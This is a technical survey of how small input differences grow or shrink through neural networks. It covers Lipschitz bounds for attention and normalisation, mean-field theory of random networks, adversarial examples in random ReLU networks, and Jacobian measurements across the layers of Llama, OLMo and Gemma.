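On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and the method of Combettes and Pesquet. Fazlyab and colleagues also report that the true constants were close to the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound. But this norm can exceed the true constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the norm is 2, while the true constant is 1. The norm is a lower limit on the bound LipSDP can return, because the slope condition also permits neurons that never switch off. A bound close to this norm is therefore nearly as tight as LipSDP's assumptions allow, but the network's true constant could still be smaller.

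### Attention

A matrix layer applies the same weights to every input, but an attention block computes its averaging weights from the input. Kim and colleagues prove that standard dot-product attention therefore has no global Lipschitz constant.

Their proof is easiest to follow when each position holds a single number. Let three positions hold x, s and −s. The output at the first position is a weighted average of the three numbers, with weights proportional to exp(x·x), exp(x·s) and exp(−x·s). At x = 0, the weights are equal, the output is 0, and the derivative of the output with respect to x is the variance of the three numbers plus 1/3, or (2s² + 1)/3. This derivative is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no constant bounds the derivative for every input.

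The gain is so high because x controls the attention weights. With s = 100, raising x from 0 to 0.1 multiplies the second position's weight by about 22,000 relative to the first, and the output rises from 0 to nearly 100. Kim and colleagues suggest that training may become unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large. They also propose a variant that scores pairs of positions by their distance instead of their dot product. This variant does have a global constant for any fixed number of positions.

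Standard attention has a finite constant if its inputs are bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove such a bound for n tokens whose vectors have length at most r. With its constants, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, restate it, the bound for one attention head is

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²r⁴(4n + 1) + n).

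The matrix V produces the values that the head averages, A combines the matrices that score pairs of tokens, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. If ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and r are all 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. The bound grows with the square root of the length because many positions can attend to the same token. If all n positions put their full weight on one token and that token's value moves by 1, every output moves by 1, and the combined Euclidean distance is √n.

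Castin and colleagues show that this growth rate is the best possible up to a certain length, which depends on r and A. For longer inputs, a second bound that does not depend on n can be lower:

‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖r²) · exp(2‖A‖r²).

When all three quantities are 1, this bound is about 30, which is already tighter than the first bound at 100 tokens. But it grows exponentially with r². For r = 3 it is about 1.8 billion, while the first bound is roughly 3,100 for 10,000 tokens. Castin and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is mostly unavoidable for a bound that holds for every length.

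Castin and colleagues computed local Lipschitz constants for attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2. On real text, the constants grew roughly as n to the power ¼, where n is the input length, compared with √n in the worst case. An input 100 times as long therefore has a constant about 3 times as large, rather than 10 times. They also constructed inputs to the same layers for which the constant grew as √n, so the trained weights do not prevent worst-case growth.

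A newer bound, which Luo and colleagues reproduce from Yudin and colleagues (2025), takes the actual attention pattern into account. One of its terms depends on the gain of the softmax, which is how strongly its output responds to a change in its scores. This gain is never more than ½, although earlier papers used 1. It reaches ½ when two tokens share the weight equally. It falls to about 0.02 if one of the two has 99% of the weight, and to 0.001 if 1,000 tokens share the weight equally. Attention is therefore less sensitive to its scores when it is very concentrated or spread very evenly over many tokens than when it is split equally between two.

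Another approach allows unbounded inputs but gives a weaker guarantee. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (Cole, Nelsen and Furuya, 2026) treats the input as a distribution of token vectors in which very long vectors are possible but very rare. It proves that transformers without normalisation are then Hölder continuous, meaning that an input distance r gives an output distance of at most C·r^γ for some constant C and some power γ. Suppose C = 1 and γ = ½. An input distance of 10⁻⁶ then permits an output distance of 10⁻³, a gain of 1,000, and an input distance of 10⁻¹² permits 10⁻⁶, a gain of a million. The permitted gain grows without limit as the input distance shrinks, but the output distance still goes to zero.

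### Normalisation near zero

Transformers normalise the inputs to attention, which bounds them. RMSNorm without its learned weights rescales every vector with d entries to length √d. Castin and colleagues point out that one can absorb the learned weights and the factor √d into the attention matrices and then apply the bound for bounded inputs with r = 1.

But RMSNorm itself has no global Lipschitz constant. A small step along x changes only its length, which RMSNorm discards, so the gain in that direction is 0. A small step of length t at right angles to x turns the vector by an angle of about t/‖x‖. The output has length √d and turns by the same angle, so it moves by √d·t/‖x‖. The Jacobian combines the two cases:

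J(x) = (√d/‖x‖) · (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²).

Here I is the identity matrix, and the bracket removes the part of a perturbation that lies along x. The gain in every remaining direction is √d/‖x‖. It is 0.28 at (3, 4) and 28 at (0.03, 0.04), and it rises without limit as the vector shrinks. The function is not continuous at zero, since a tiny vector and its negative are almost identical but have outputs 2√d apart. LayerNorm has the same problem with vectors whose entries are almost equal, such as (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), whose distance it increased 200-fold in the earlier example. Cole and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because it is not continuous.

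In practice, the software adds a small constant ε to the mean square of the entries before taking the root, which limits the gain to 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. Szegedy and colleagues gave a bound of this type in 2013 for a similar normalisation step in image networks. The limit on the gain makes the product bound finite, but each normalisation step multiplies that bound by 1,000, even if no actual representation comes close to zero.

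A bound for a known range of representation lengths is much more useful. In a transformer block of the form h + F(normalise(h)), the added branch has a local constant c of at most √d·L_F/‖h‖, where L_F is the constant of F on normalised inputs. For attention, ‖h‖ must be the length of the shortest vector at any position. If √d·L_F is 10, the bound on c is 0.1 for representations of length 100 and 0.01 for representations of length 1,000. Over 100 blocks, the maximum gain of (1 + c)^100 is then about 13,800 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Representations tend to lengthen with depth, which tightens the bound on later blocks provided that L_F does not grow as fast.

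### How loose the product is in practice

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the gap between upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of ResNet50, an image classifier. The upper bound was the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The lower bound was the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian across 200,000 ImageNet images. The two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already about 10²⁷ with random weights, before training, so depth alone was enough to make it enormous.

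A bound of L = 10²⁷ is useless for certification. With a margin of 10, it certifies only a distance of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, while the 32-bit numbers commonly used to store pixel values cannot represent a change smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ near 1. A transformer's proved bound can be as large as 10²⁶⁴, even when its designers limited the gain of its layers during training.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to the largest gain that matters in practice. To test this, they blended the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. For the smaller network, ResNet18, they computed the norms at a million of these mixtures, and the distribution shifted upwards by less than a factor of 2.

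They also trained a small ReLU classifier to separate three overlapping groups of points in a square, a toy case in which they could check almost the whole input space. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 at a million points spread across the square, while the product bound was 389.1. The norm was highest near the boundaries between classes. Because the groups overlapped, some training points lay close to those boundaries, so the largest norm at the training points was within 6% of the largest found across the square.

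A large upper bound does not show that a network is fragile. Scaman and Virmaux did not determine whether AlexNet's true Lipschitz constant was close to their bounds in the millions, and the later measurements on other image networks suggest that most of such a bound is overestimation. Even a network with a large true constant may not be fragile, because it may reach that constant only at inputs that never occur, or in a direction that raises all the logits together and leaves the decision unchanged.

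A lower bound from samples proves that the constant is at least as large as the largest gain found, but the gain may be higher at points nobody tried. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, the largest gain at the data points was 10.0, over 40% below the 17.1 found by grid search, even though the network had only two inputs. With two inputs, a million points can cover a square at intervals of a hundredth of a unit. But an ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values, and trying just two settings for each would take more than 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ images. Mixtures of real images cover only a small part of this space. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds, and a sample of Jacobians could miss a region of unusually high gain in the same way.

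## What happens to small differences in networks with random weights

A worst-case bound must cover the most damaging perturbation, however rare. Theorists study networks with random weights to learn what usually happens to a perturbation. Training usually starts from random weights, and the randomness simplifies the mathematics because each neuron in a wide layer adds up so many independent terms that the layer's overall statistics hardly vary from one random draw to the next.

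Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, developed this theory for fully connected networks. Let h be the list of numbers that enter a layer's neurons and φ the activation function, so that the next layer receives

h_next = Wφ(h) + b.

The entries of W are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the previous layer. The biases b have variance σ_b². Dividing the variance by N keeps the sums at the same scale however wide the layer is.

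### The length map and the correlation map

Let q be the squared length of h divided by N. Every entry of h_next is a sum of many independent random terms, so it approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0. Its variance is

q_next = σ_w² · E[φ(√q·z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal variable and E stands for the average over z. Poole and colleagues call this the length map. For tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, repeating the map brings q to a fixed value q*, often within four layers, whatever the length of the original input. Without biases, q* is 0 if σ_w is below 1, so the network shrinks every input towards zero. If σ_w is above 1, short inputs lengthen and long ones shorten until they reach q*.

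Once two inputs have the same length, only the angle between them matters. Let c be their correlation, which here is the same as their cosine similarity. The relative distance between them is then √(2(1 − c)). The correlation map gives the value of c one layer later:

c_next = (σ_w² · E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where u₁ and u₂ are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c. If c = 1, then u₁ and u₂ are equal and the formula gives c_next = 1, since identical inputs stay identical. For inputs that are merely close, the outcome depends on the slope of the map at c = 1, which is

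χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q*·z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. A correlation of 1 − ε becomes about 1 − χ₁ε after one layer. Because the squared distance is proportional to 1 − c, each layer multiplies the squared distance by χ₁ and the distance itself by √χ₁.

The formula also follows from tracking a small perturbation through one layer. The activation function multiplies each entry of the perturbation by the local slope, and the random matrix then multiplies its squared length by σ_w² on average. If σ_w² is 4 and the squared slope averages 0.3, χ₁ is 1.2.

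Nearby inputs converge when χ₁ is below 1, which is the ordered regime, and separate when it is above 1, which is the chaotic regime. Over 50 layers, a small distance is multiplied by 1.2²⁵, or about 95, if χ₁ = 1.2, and by 0.8²⁵, or about 0.004, if χ₁ = 0.8. The Lyapunov exponent is half the natural logarithm of χ₁, which is about 0.09 for χ₁ = 1.2 and −0.11 for χ₁ = 0.8.

Growth in the chaotic regime is limited because two vectors of the same length are never more than twice that length apart. A relative distance of 0.001 can grow 95-fold to 0.095, but a relative distance of 0.1 can't grow by the same factor, since 9.5 is above the maximum of 2. The correlation instead settles at a value c* below 1. With very large weights, c* is close to 0, so almost any two inputs end up nearly at right angles, with a relative distance of about 1.41. *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*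 (2018) describes the layers in the chaotic regime as expanding and folding space. The expansion separates neighbouring points, while the folding keeps all points within a limited region.

Both regimes therefore erase information about how far apart two inputs originally were, because every pair ends up together in the ordered regime and the same distance apart in the chaotic regime. Poole and colleagues found that correlations in tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer typically took about 20 layers to approach their final value.

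Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, expressed this rate as a depth scale ξ. The gap between c and its final value shrinks roughly as e^(−l/ξ) over l layers. In the ordered regime, ξ = −1/ln χ₁, which is about 4.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.8 and about 100 for χ₁ = 0.99. The depth scale becomes infinite at χ₁ = 1, the boundary known as the edge of chaos.

χ₁ also affects training. Training adjusts early layers using gradients, the derivatives of the network's error, which the algorithm computes backwards from the output. The average squared size of the gradients changes by a factor of χ₁ at each layer, so they vanish in the ordered regime and explode in the chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of many depths on handwritten digits and small photographs, and training succeeded only when the depth was not much greater than ξ.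 Very deep networks of this kind therefore have to start with weights near the edge of chaos.

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, removes this boundary. Suppose two copies of one input pass through the network with different neurons switched off. If each neuron stays on with probability 0.9 and there are no biases, the formula of Schoenholz and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.9 after one layer, which corresponds to a relative distance of about 0.45. Identical inputs therefore separate for any choice of weight variance, and ξ stays finite.

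### Random ReLU networks

On average, half the neurons in a random ReLU layer are on, so the average squared slope is ½ for every q, and

χ₁ = σ_w²/2.

He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, sets the weight variance to 2/N and therefore gives χ₁ = 1. Without biases, it also preserves length, because ReLU halves the mean square of its normally distributed inputs by setting the negative ones to zero, and the factor of 2 offsets this.

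With any other variance, lengths and small distances change by the same factor. For a variance of 1/N, each layer multiplies both by 0.71, so the relative distance stays the same. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much a ReLU network's output changes, on average, under small random perturbations of the input. With variance 1/N, their bound contains the factor (√2/2)^(L−2), where L is the number of layers, which is about 0.00000006 at 50 layers. They conclude that depth makes such networks more robust. But the signal also shrinks, as they note in explaining why these networks are hard to train. Dividing all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by √2 only multiplies its logits by a constant, so every input keeps its class.

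When random noise multiplies every activation in a ReLU network, as in dropout, the weights need a different variance. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) sets it to 2/(μ₂N), where μ₂ is the average square of the noise. For dropout that keeps 90% of neurons and scales up their activations to compensate, this is about 1.8/N.

The value χ₁ = 1 describes only very small distances. For larger ones, the correlation map of a ReLU layer without biases is

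c_next = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

Even at its critical variance, a random ReLU network gradually turns all inputs towards the same direction. Two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and about 0.99 after 50. Small distances are much more stable, and a relative distance of 1% is still about 0.95% after 50 layers.

### Residual connections

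Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed random networks with residual connections but no normalisation. They found that the effect on small differences between inputs depends strongly on the activation function.

A tanh block can add only a limited amount, because tanh never exceeds 1. The vector it adds is nearly perpendicular to the existing one, because the block's weights are random. Each block therefore adds about the same amount to the squared length, which grows in proportion to the number of blocks l. The squared distance between the vectors for two different inputs also grows in proportion to l, so their distance grows as √l and their relative distance approaches a constant.

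The cosine also approaches that constant slowly. The gap between them shrinks with the number of blocks, l, as l to a power between −0.36 and −0.5. With an exponent of −0.36, a network needs 100 times as many blocks to reduce the gap about fivefold. In a plain tanh network away from the edge of chaos, the gap shrinks by a fixed factor at every layer.

Yang and Schoenholz also studied functions that return x to the power α for positive x and 0 otherwise. For α below 1, lengths and distances again grow polynomially. For α = ½, the squared length grows as l².

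With ordinary ReLU (α = 1), the squared length grows exponentially, because ReLU's output is proportional to its input and so every block multiplies the squared length by a constant. For one choice of variances that Yang and Schoenholz tried, the constant is about 2.27, and the numbers became too large for the computer after around 100 layers. Distances between inputs also grow exponentially, but the angle between them still shrinks toward zero, with 1 − c falling as 1/l². The relative distance therefore shrinks roughly as 1/l.

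With tanh, the difference between two given inputs grows polynomially after many blocks. An infinitesimal perturbation grows faster, as exp(c√l), where l is the depth and c is a constant. This is still slower than ordinary exponential growth, because quadrupling the depth only doubles the exponent. For two actual inputs, the faster growth ends once they are far enough apart for the bounds on tanh's output to matter.

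### The length of a curve

Two inputs can also be the ends of a continuous path, and the length of that path shows how much the network stretches everything between them. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, took curves such as a circular arc between two digit images and followed them through random networks. They prove a lower bound on the expected length after d layers. For ReLU networks with k neurons per layer, the original length is multiplied by at least

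O(σ_w√k / √(k + 1))^d.

The exponent is the depth. The width k has little effect because √k/√(k + 1) is already 0.995 for 100 neurons. The proof uses the part of each small step that is perpendicular to the current representation, so the theorem applies to curved paths but not straight lines.

The O notation hides a constant that is also raised to the power, so the bound implies exponential growth only if σ_w is large enough. The theory of Poole and colleagues gives the growth rate for wide networks. Each ReLU layer multiplies the length of every tiny step along a curve, and therefore the length of the whole curve, by about σ_w/√2. With σ_w² = 4, a curve becomes about 32 times as long after ten layers, while with σ_w² = 2 its length stays roughly constant.

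The path between two points can keep getting longer after the points have stopped moving apart. Poole and colleagues passed a circle through random tanh networks and found that, with large weights, it became tangled. Any two points on it were a limited distance apart, but the path between them wound back and forth. Raghu and colleagues found that the number of times the neurons of a random network switch state along a path is proportional to the path's length. A longer path therefore passes through more regions, and the network applies a different linear function in each.

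Raghu and colleagues also tested the effect of depth in a trained image network by adding noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the early layers, where a disturbance still has to pass through more layers.

### Random transformers

*Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers* (Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to attention. The analysis covers distances between tokens in the same sequence, rather than between two prompts. Attention averages over tokens, which draws them together, while feed-forward blocks with large random weights push them apart. All tokens collapse onto a single line if attention has the stronger effect, but if the feed-forward blocks do, nearby tokens separate until the angle between every pair is the same.

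One set of transformers changed from collapse to separation at a feed-forward σ_w of about 2. Simulations with 16 layers and 256 tokens closely matched the predicted lengths and angles. At the boundary, the difference between the tokens' cosine and 1 shrinks only as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, instead of exponentially.

Cowsik and colleagues also calculated a second exponent from the Jacobian of the whole transformer. Unlike the first, it applies to two slightly different prompts, because it describes the average squared gain for small changes to all the tokens. In plain fully connected networks, inputs begin to separate and gradients begin to explode at the same value of χ₁, but in transformers the two boundaries differ, so tokens can collapse while the average gain grows. The two exponents before training predicted the test loss after training, which was lowest when both were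 zero.

Cowsik and colleagues scaled down the residual stream before adding each block's output, to keep the representation's length steady. Standard transformers omit this scaling. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) analyses the standard design, with normalisation before each block. The representation's squared length then grows in proportion to the number of blocks, as in a tanh residual network.

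Normalisation divides by this growing length, so later blocks respond less and less to a perturbation of fixed size. In Alekseev's simplified formula, a feed-forward block multiplies the average squared gain by 1 + s/q, where q is the squared length per entry and s depends on the weights. Attention has almost no direct effect on the average squared gain, because it averages over many tokens and their independent perturbations largely cancel.

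Suppose attention also adds nothing to the length and q starts at s. Each feed-forward block then adds s to q, so the successive factors are 1 + 1/1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/3 and so on. Their product after 100 blocks is 101, which means a small distance grows only about tenfold. The representation lengthens by the same factor, so the relative distance doesn't change. If attention does lengthen the representation, the relative distance shrinks.

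Some recent designs replace LayerNorm with a tanh-like function applied to each entry. The average squared slope of such a function falls only as 1/√q. If block b multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 1/√b, then after 100 blocks the squared distance has grown about 15 million-fold and the distance about 3,900-fold. This growth is still slower than exponential, but Alekseev found that these designs were more sensitive to depth and initial weights during training.

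Alekseev also compared the theory with a 128-block vision transformer with random weights, using photographs as inputs. In the middle and deep blocks, the predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values. However, the theory assumes that every token attends almost equally to all the others, so it leaves out cases where a small change redirects attention from one token to another, which is how attention can reach its very large worst-case gains.

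*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) measured Lyapunov exponents in trained models that apply self-attention repeatedly. Normalisation kept the exponents concentrated around zero. In the models with high accuracy, the largest exponent was about 0.1, which is slightly chaotic. As long as it stays small, a perturbation in the most sensitive direction then grows by about 10% per step, or almost 150-fold over 50 steps. Models with a more constrained, symmetric form of attention had negative exponents and lower accuracy.

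### Adversarial examples without training

In a random network, the worst-case bound on how much a small perturbation grows can be far larger than its typical growth. A large square matrix with weight variance 2/N has a spectral norm of about 2.83, but the matrix and a ReLU together have a gain of 1 for a typical perturbation. After 50 such layers, the product of the spectral norms is about 4 × 10²², while a typical small perturbation still has roughly its original length.

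Much of that product is overestimation, but random networks do have adversarial examples. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, consider a network f with ℓ hidden layers, no biases, independent normal weights and a single output, whose sign can serve as a choice between two classes. They prove that for any fixed non-zero input x with d entries, with probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient (or directly against it) reverses the sign of the output. The output after the step is at least as large in size as before, and the step's length relative to x is at most

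c₃ · √(ln(1/δ) / d).

The constant c₃ grows exponentially with the number of layers but does not depend on d. For a fixed depth, the step therefore becomes negligible compared with the input as d increases.

The simplest case is a linear function, f(x) = w·x, with a random w. In a space with many dimensions d, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d in size. For d = 10,000, this is 0.01, so the size of w·x is only about 1% of the product of the two lengths. Moving x along w by about 1% of x's length, in the direction that shrinks the output, brings the output to zero, and moving it by 2% reverses the output's sign. A random step of the same length is almost perpendicular to w and changes the output by only about 1% as much. Random noise would usually have to be about as long as x itself to reverse the sign.

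Bartlett and colleagues show that the linear argument still works for wide random ReLU networks, because the gradient changes very little near x. Their proof also limits how far the hidden representations can move. When the layers have similar widths, the distance between the two representations at each hidden layer grows by at most a power of the logarithm of the width, which is small compared with the length of the representation. So the two inputs can stay relatively close at every hidden layer and still produce outputs with opposite signs. The output depends only on the last hidden representation's component along the final weight vector. That component is small for the original input, so a small change in it can flip the output's sign.

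The theorem requires the narrowest layer, including the input, to have at least

c₁ · (ln d_max)^c₂ · ln(1/δ)

entries, where d_max is the width of the widest layer and c₁ and c₂ depend on the depth. The widths may differ greatly, and it is enough if each is at most a fixed power of any other and all are sufficiently large. But the proof uses an exponent of 240ℓ. With one hidden layer and a maximum width of 10,000, the logarithmic factor alone is about 10²³¹, so the guarantee covers no network that anyone could build. Evidence for realistic sizes comes from experiments. Bartlett and colleagues cite earlier work, by two of them and others, that found adversarial examples in deeper random networks.

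They also prove that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows as a sufficiently high power of d, a random ReLU network has a constant probability of computing an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. This happens because the ReLU correlation map turns all inputs towards the same direction as depth increases. How sensitivity declines between a few layers and very many is still an open question.

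### From random to trained weights

All these calculations depend on independent weights, but training makes weights depend on the data and on one another. After training, an average gain can fail to describe the directions that matter most. For example, training could add one highly sensitive direction to a wide layer. This would hardly change what happens to a random perturbation, but it would greatly lengthen a difference between two classes that lies along that direction. Fernando and Guitchounts measured a large drop in the effective number of sensitive directions, which suggests that training does make such selective changes.

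The theory's success in predicting which networks can be trained does not show that it describes them after training. Gradients have to reach the early layers when training starts, regardless of the layers' gains when it ends. Yang and Schoenholz also found that different quantities predicted final accuracy for different activation functions. For tanh networks, the best initial weights limited the growth of gradients, while for ReLU networks, the best ones separated inputs as far as possible without numerical overflow.

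Results for random weights can still hold after training in one setting, which theorists call the lazy regime. In this regime, the network is very wide and its weights are scaled so that it can fit the data while each weight barely changes. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for deep networks in this regime, but when the weights change substantially, they can prove one only for two-layer networks early in training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour that makes random ones vulnerable.

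## Measurements of growth and decay across the layers of trained networks

Theory predicts the gains of a network with random weights, but researchers have to measure those of a trained network. They can add a perturbation at one layer and follow it through the later layers, or compute Jacobians at sampled points. Perturbations fade with depth in some of these experiments and grow in others.

### Noise in image classifiers

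In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added Gaussian noise with 10% of the input's norm to the input of one layer and measured the relative distance between the disturbed and undisturbed representations at each later layer. This distance fell rapidly with depth.

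The noise itself need not have become shorter. Relative distance also falls when a layer lengthens the image's representation more than it lengthens the noise. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, so a matrix A acting on n numbers multiplies its length by about ‖A‖_F/√n. Here ‖A‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. An image's representation can do better if it lies along the directions that A stretches most. The layer cushion measures how much better. It is the largest number μ for which

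‖Ah‖ ≥ μ · ‖A‖_F · ‖h‖

holds for the layer's input h on every training image. The matrix then multiplies the relative size of Gaussian noise by at most about 1/(μ√n).

The matrix in the earlier example, with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.5, has a Frobenius norm of 18.7. When the representation lies along the most-stretched direction, the cushion is 0.53 and 10% noise falls to about 0.6%. The cushion is only about 0.03 for a representation in a typical random direction, and the noise stays at 10%.

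VGG-19 had a much larger cushion after training than with random weights, especially from layer 8 upwards, where most of its weights are. Arora and colleagues also trained two copies of AlexNet, one on the correct labels and one on randomly shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but the first classified 77% of new images correctly and the second only 10%, which is chance. The copy trained on correct labels had the larger cushion, so fitting the data is not enough to produce a large one. A large cushion seems to depend on learning patterns that many images share.

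The cushion does not protect against a deliberately chosen perturbation. In the example, a perturbation along the most-stretched direction grows tenfold, as the representation does, so it stays at 10% of the representation's size.

Raghu and colleagues added noise to the weights of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, one layer at a time. Noise of size 0.25 lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points when added to the first layer and by about 2 when added to the fifth. They attribute the difference to the perturbation growing as it passes through later layers.

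This result is hard to compare with the fading noise in VGG-19, although the two seem to conflict. Raghu and colleagues measured accuracy, which does not show how far the representations moved. A convolutional layer also applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so an error in those weights shifts the output in a similar way everywhere and does not average out like independent noise. Arora and colleagues had to account for such correlated errors when they extended their proofs to convolutional networks.

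Raghu and colleagues also followed a curve between two photographs through a network during training. At the start of training, the curve's length did not grow exponentially with depth. Training increased the variance of the weights in every layer, and the length then grew exponentially with depth, except at layers that reduce the number of values. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and spread over a group of images, reduced this growth. Exponential growth is compatible with the result for VGG-19 because the curve's length is an absolute distance, and a network can increase the distances between photographs while making random noise relatively smaller.

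### The Jacobians of three language models

Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 text samples from Wikipedia. In Llama, each Jacobian has 4,096 singular values, one for each dimension of the residual stream.

Llama's 32 layers, numbered from 0, fall into three groups:

| Layers | Largest gain divided by smallest | Self-alignment |
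|---|---:|---:|
| 0–4 | about 10⁶ | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | 10² to 10³ | 0.30 |
| 20–31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 0.56 |

Self-alignment compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. A value of 1 means the two sets span the same space, and unrelated directions give about 0.016. By this measure, the early layers change the direction of the perturbations they amplify much more than the late layers do. OLMo and Gemma showed a similar pattern.

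In the trained models, the largest gain changes comparatively little across the middle and late layers. The ratio of the largest gain to the smallest is high at both ends of the network because the smallest gain is close to zero there, so these layers nearly erase perturbations in certain directions. A ratio of a million can therefore occur without any perturbation growing a million-fold.

Late layers change the direction of perturbations less because the residual path dominates in those layers. A layer's Jacobian is I + R, where I is the identity and R is the contribution of the layer's two blocks. In Llama, the Frobenius norm of R is 96% of the full Jacobian's norm in the early layers and 52% in the late layers. This drop would be expected if the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, because normalisation then weakens the later blocks' response to perturbations.

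Comparing the OLMo model before and after training separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. With random weights, its middle and late layers had self-alignments of 0.95 and 0.98. Training lowered these to 0.65 and 0.86, so much of the turning in the middle layers is learned.

### How well neighbouring layers line up

Fernando and Guitchounts measured how closely the perturbations that each layer stretches most come out along the directions that the next layer stretches most. They compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. Two unrelated sets of directions would have an overlap of 0.016 in Llama and OLMo and 0.025 in Gemma. The average overlap was 0.016 in both Llama and Gemma. In OLMo, it was 0.016 before training and 0.032 after. Only the last pair of layers had a clearly higher overlap, from 0.05 to 0.11.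 This near-total lack of alignment helps explain why multiplying the layers' norms greatly overestimates the gain of a deep network.

However, an average over 64 directions can be low even when the layers share a single important direction. If two layers shared one direction perfectly and the other 63 overlapped only by chance, the average would be about 0.031, close to the value for trained OLMo.

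The result also depends on whether the residual path is included. Without it, trained OLMo's average overlap rises to 0.06, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14, while Llama's stays near chance. Fernando and Guitchounts cite Aubry and colleagues (2025), who also left out the residual path and found aligned directions across the layers of more than 30 models, with stronger alignment in models that had better benchmark scores. How much training aligns a transformer's blocks is therefore still in dispute.

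### Fewer directions dominate with depth

To follow a perturbation through the whole network, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and calculated the effective rank of the product. This number estimates how many directions carry most of the response. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and pᵢ is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squares, the effective rank is

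exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A layer with ten equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of exactly 10. A layer with singular values of 3 and 0.5 has an effective rank of 1.13, because almost all of the response lies along the first direction. Composing layers tends to exaggerate unequal gains. If two layers with singular values of 3 and 0.5 act in a row with their directions lined up, the combined singular values are 9 and 0.25, and the effective rank falls to 1.006.

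In Llama, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Gemma's 42 layers together had an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank fell from 326 to 42 during training, which shows that this narrowing is mostly learned.

Perturbations can persist in many directions even when the effective rank is low. If one direction has a gain of 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a gain of 1, the effective rank is only 1.06, yet no perturbation shrinks. Fernando and Guitchounts show that about seven of Llama's input directions dominate, but this does not establish their claim that only about seven "survive". A small difference along one of the other directions could still change which of two tokens with nearly equal logits has the higher one.

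### Brief amplification

Part of this narrowing comes from a property called non-normality. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector that keeps its direction. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so the sizes of its eigenvalues are also its gains, and if they are all below 1 it shrinks everything. A non-normal matrix can lengthen a vector even when all its eigenvalues are small. Consider

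M = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]],

which has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue. Applied to (0, 1), it gives (10, 0.5), which is ten times as long. Applied again and again, it gives vectors of length 10, 7.5, 5 and so on, and only the eighth application brings the length below its starting value of 1. The large entry moves the second coordinate into the first and amplifies it on the way. Since the second coordinate halves each time, this supply runs out and the eigenvalue of 0.5 eventually wins. In a network with few layers, however, the perturbation may reach the output before that happens.

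Fernando and Guitchounts split each averaged Jacobian into a part that holds the eigenvalues and a remainder that makes it non-normal. Removing the remainder from every layer raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. (The 7.1 was calculated slightly differently from the 6.7 above.) Effective rank changed in the same way in OLMo and Gemma but hardly changed in untrained OLMo. The remainder also made the composed Jacobian larger by several orders of magnitude. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the narrowing depends on the remainder's learned structure and not just on its size. The researchers altered the matrices and not the running model, so these tests do not show how a model without the remainder would process text.

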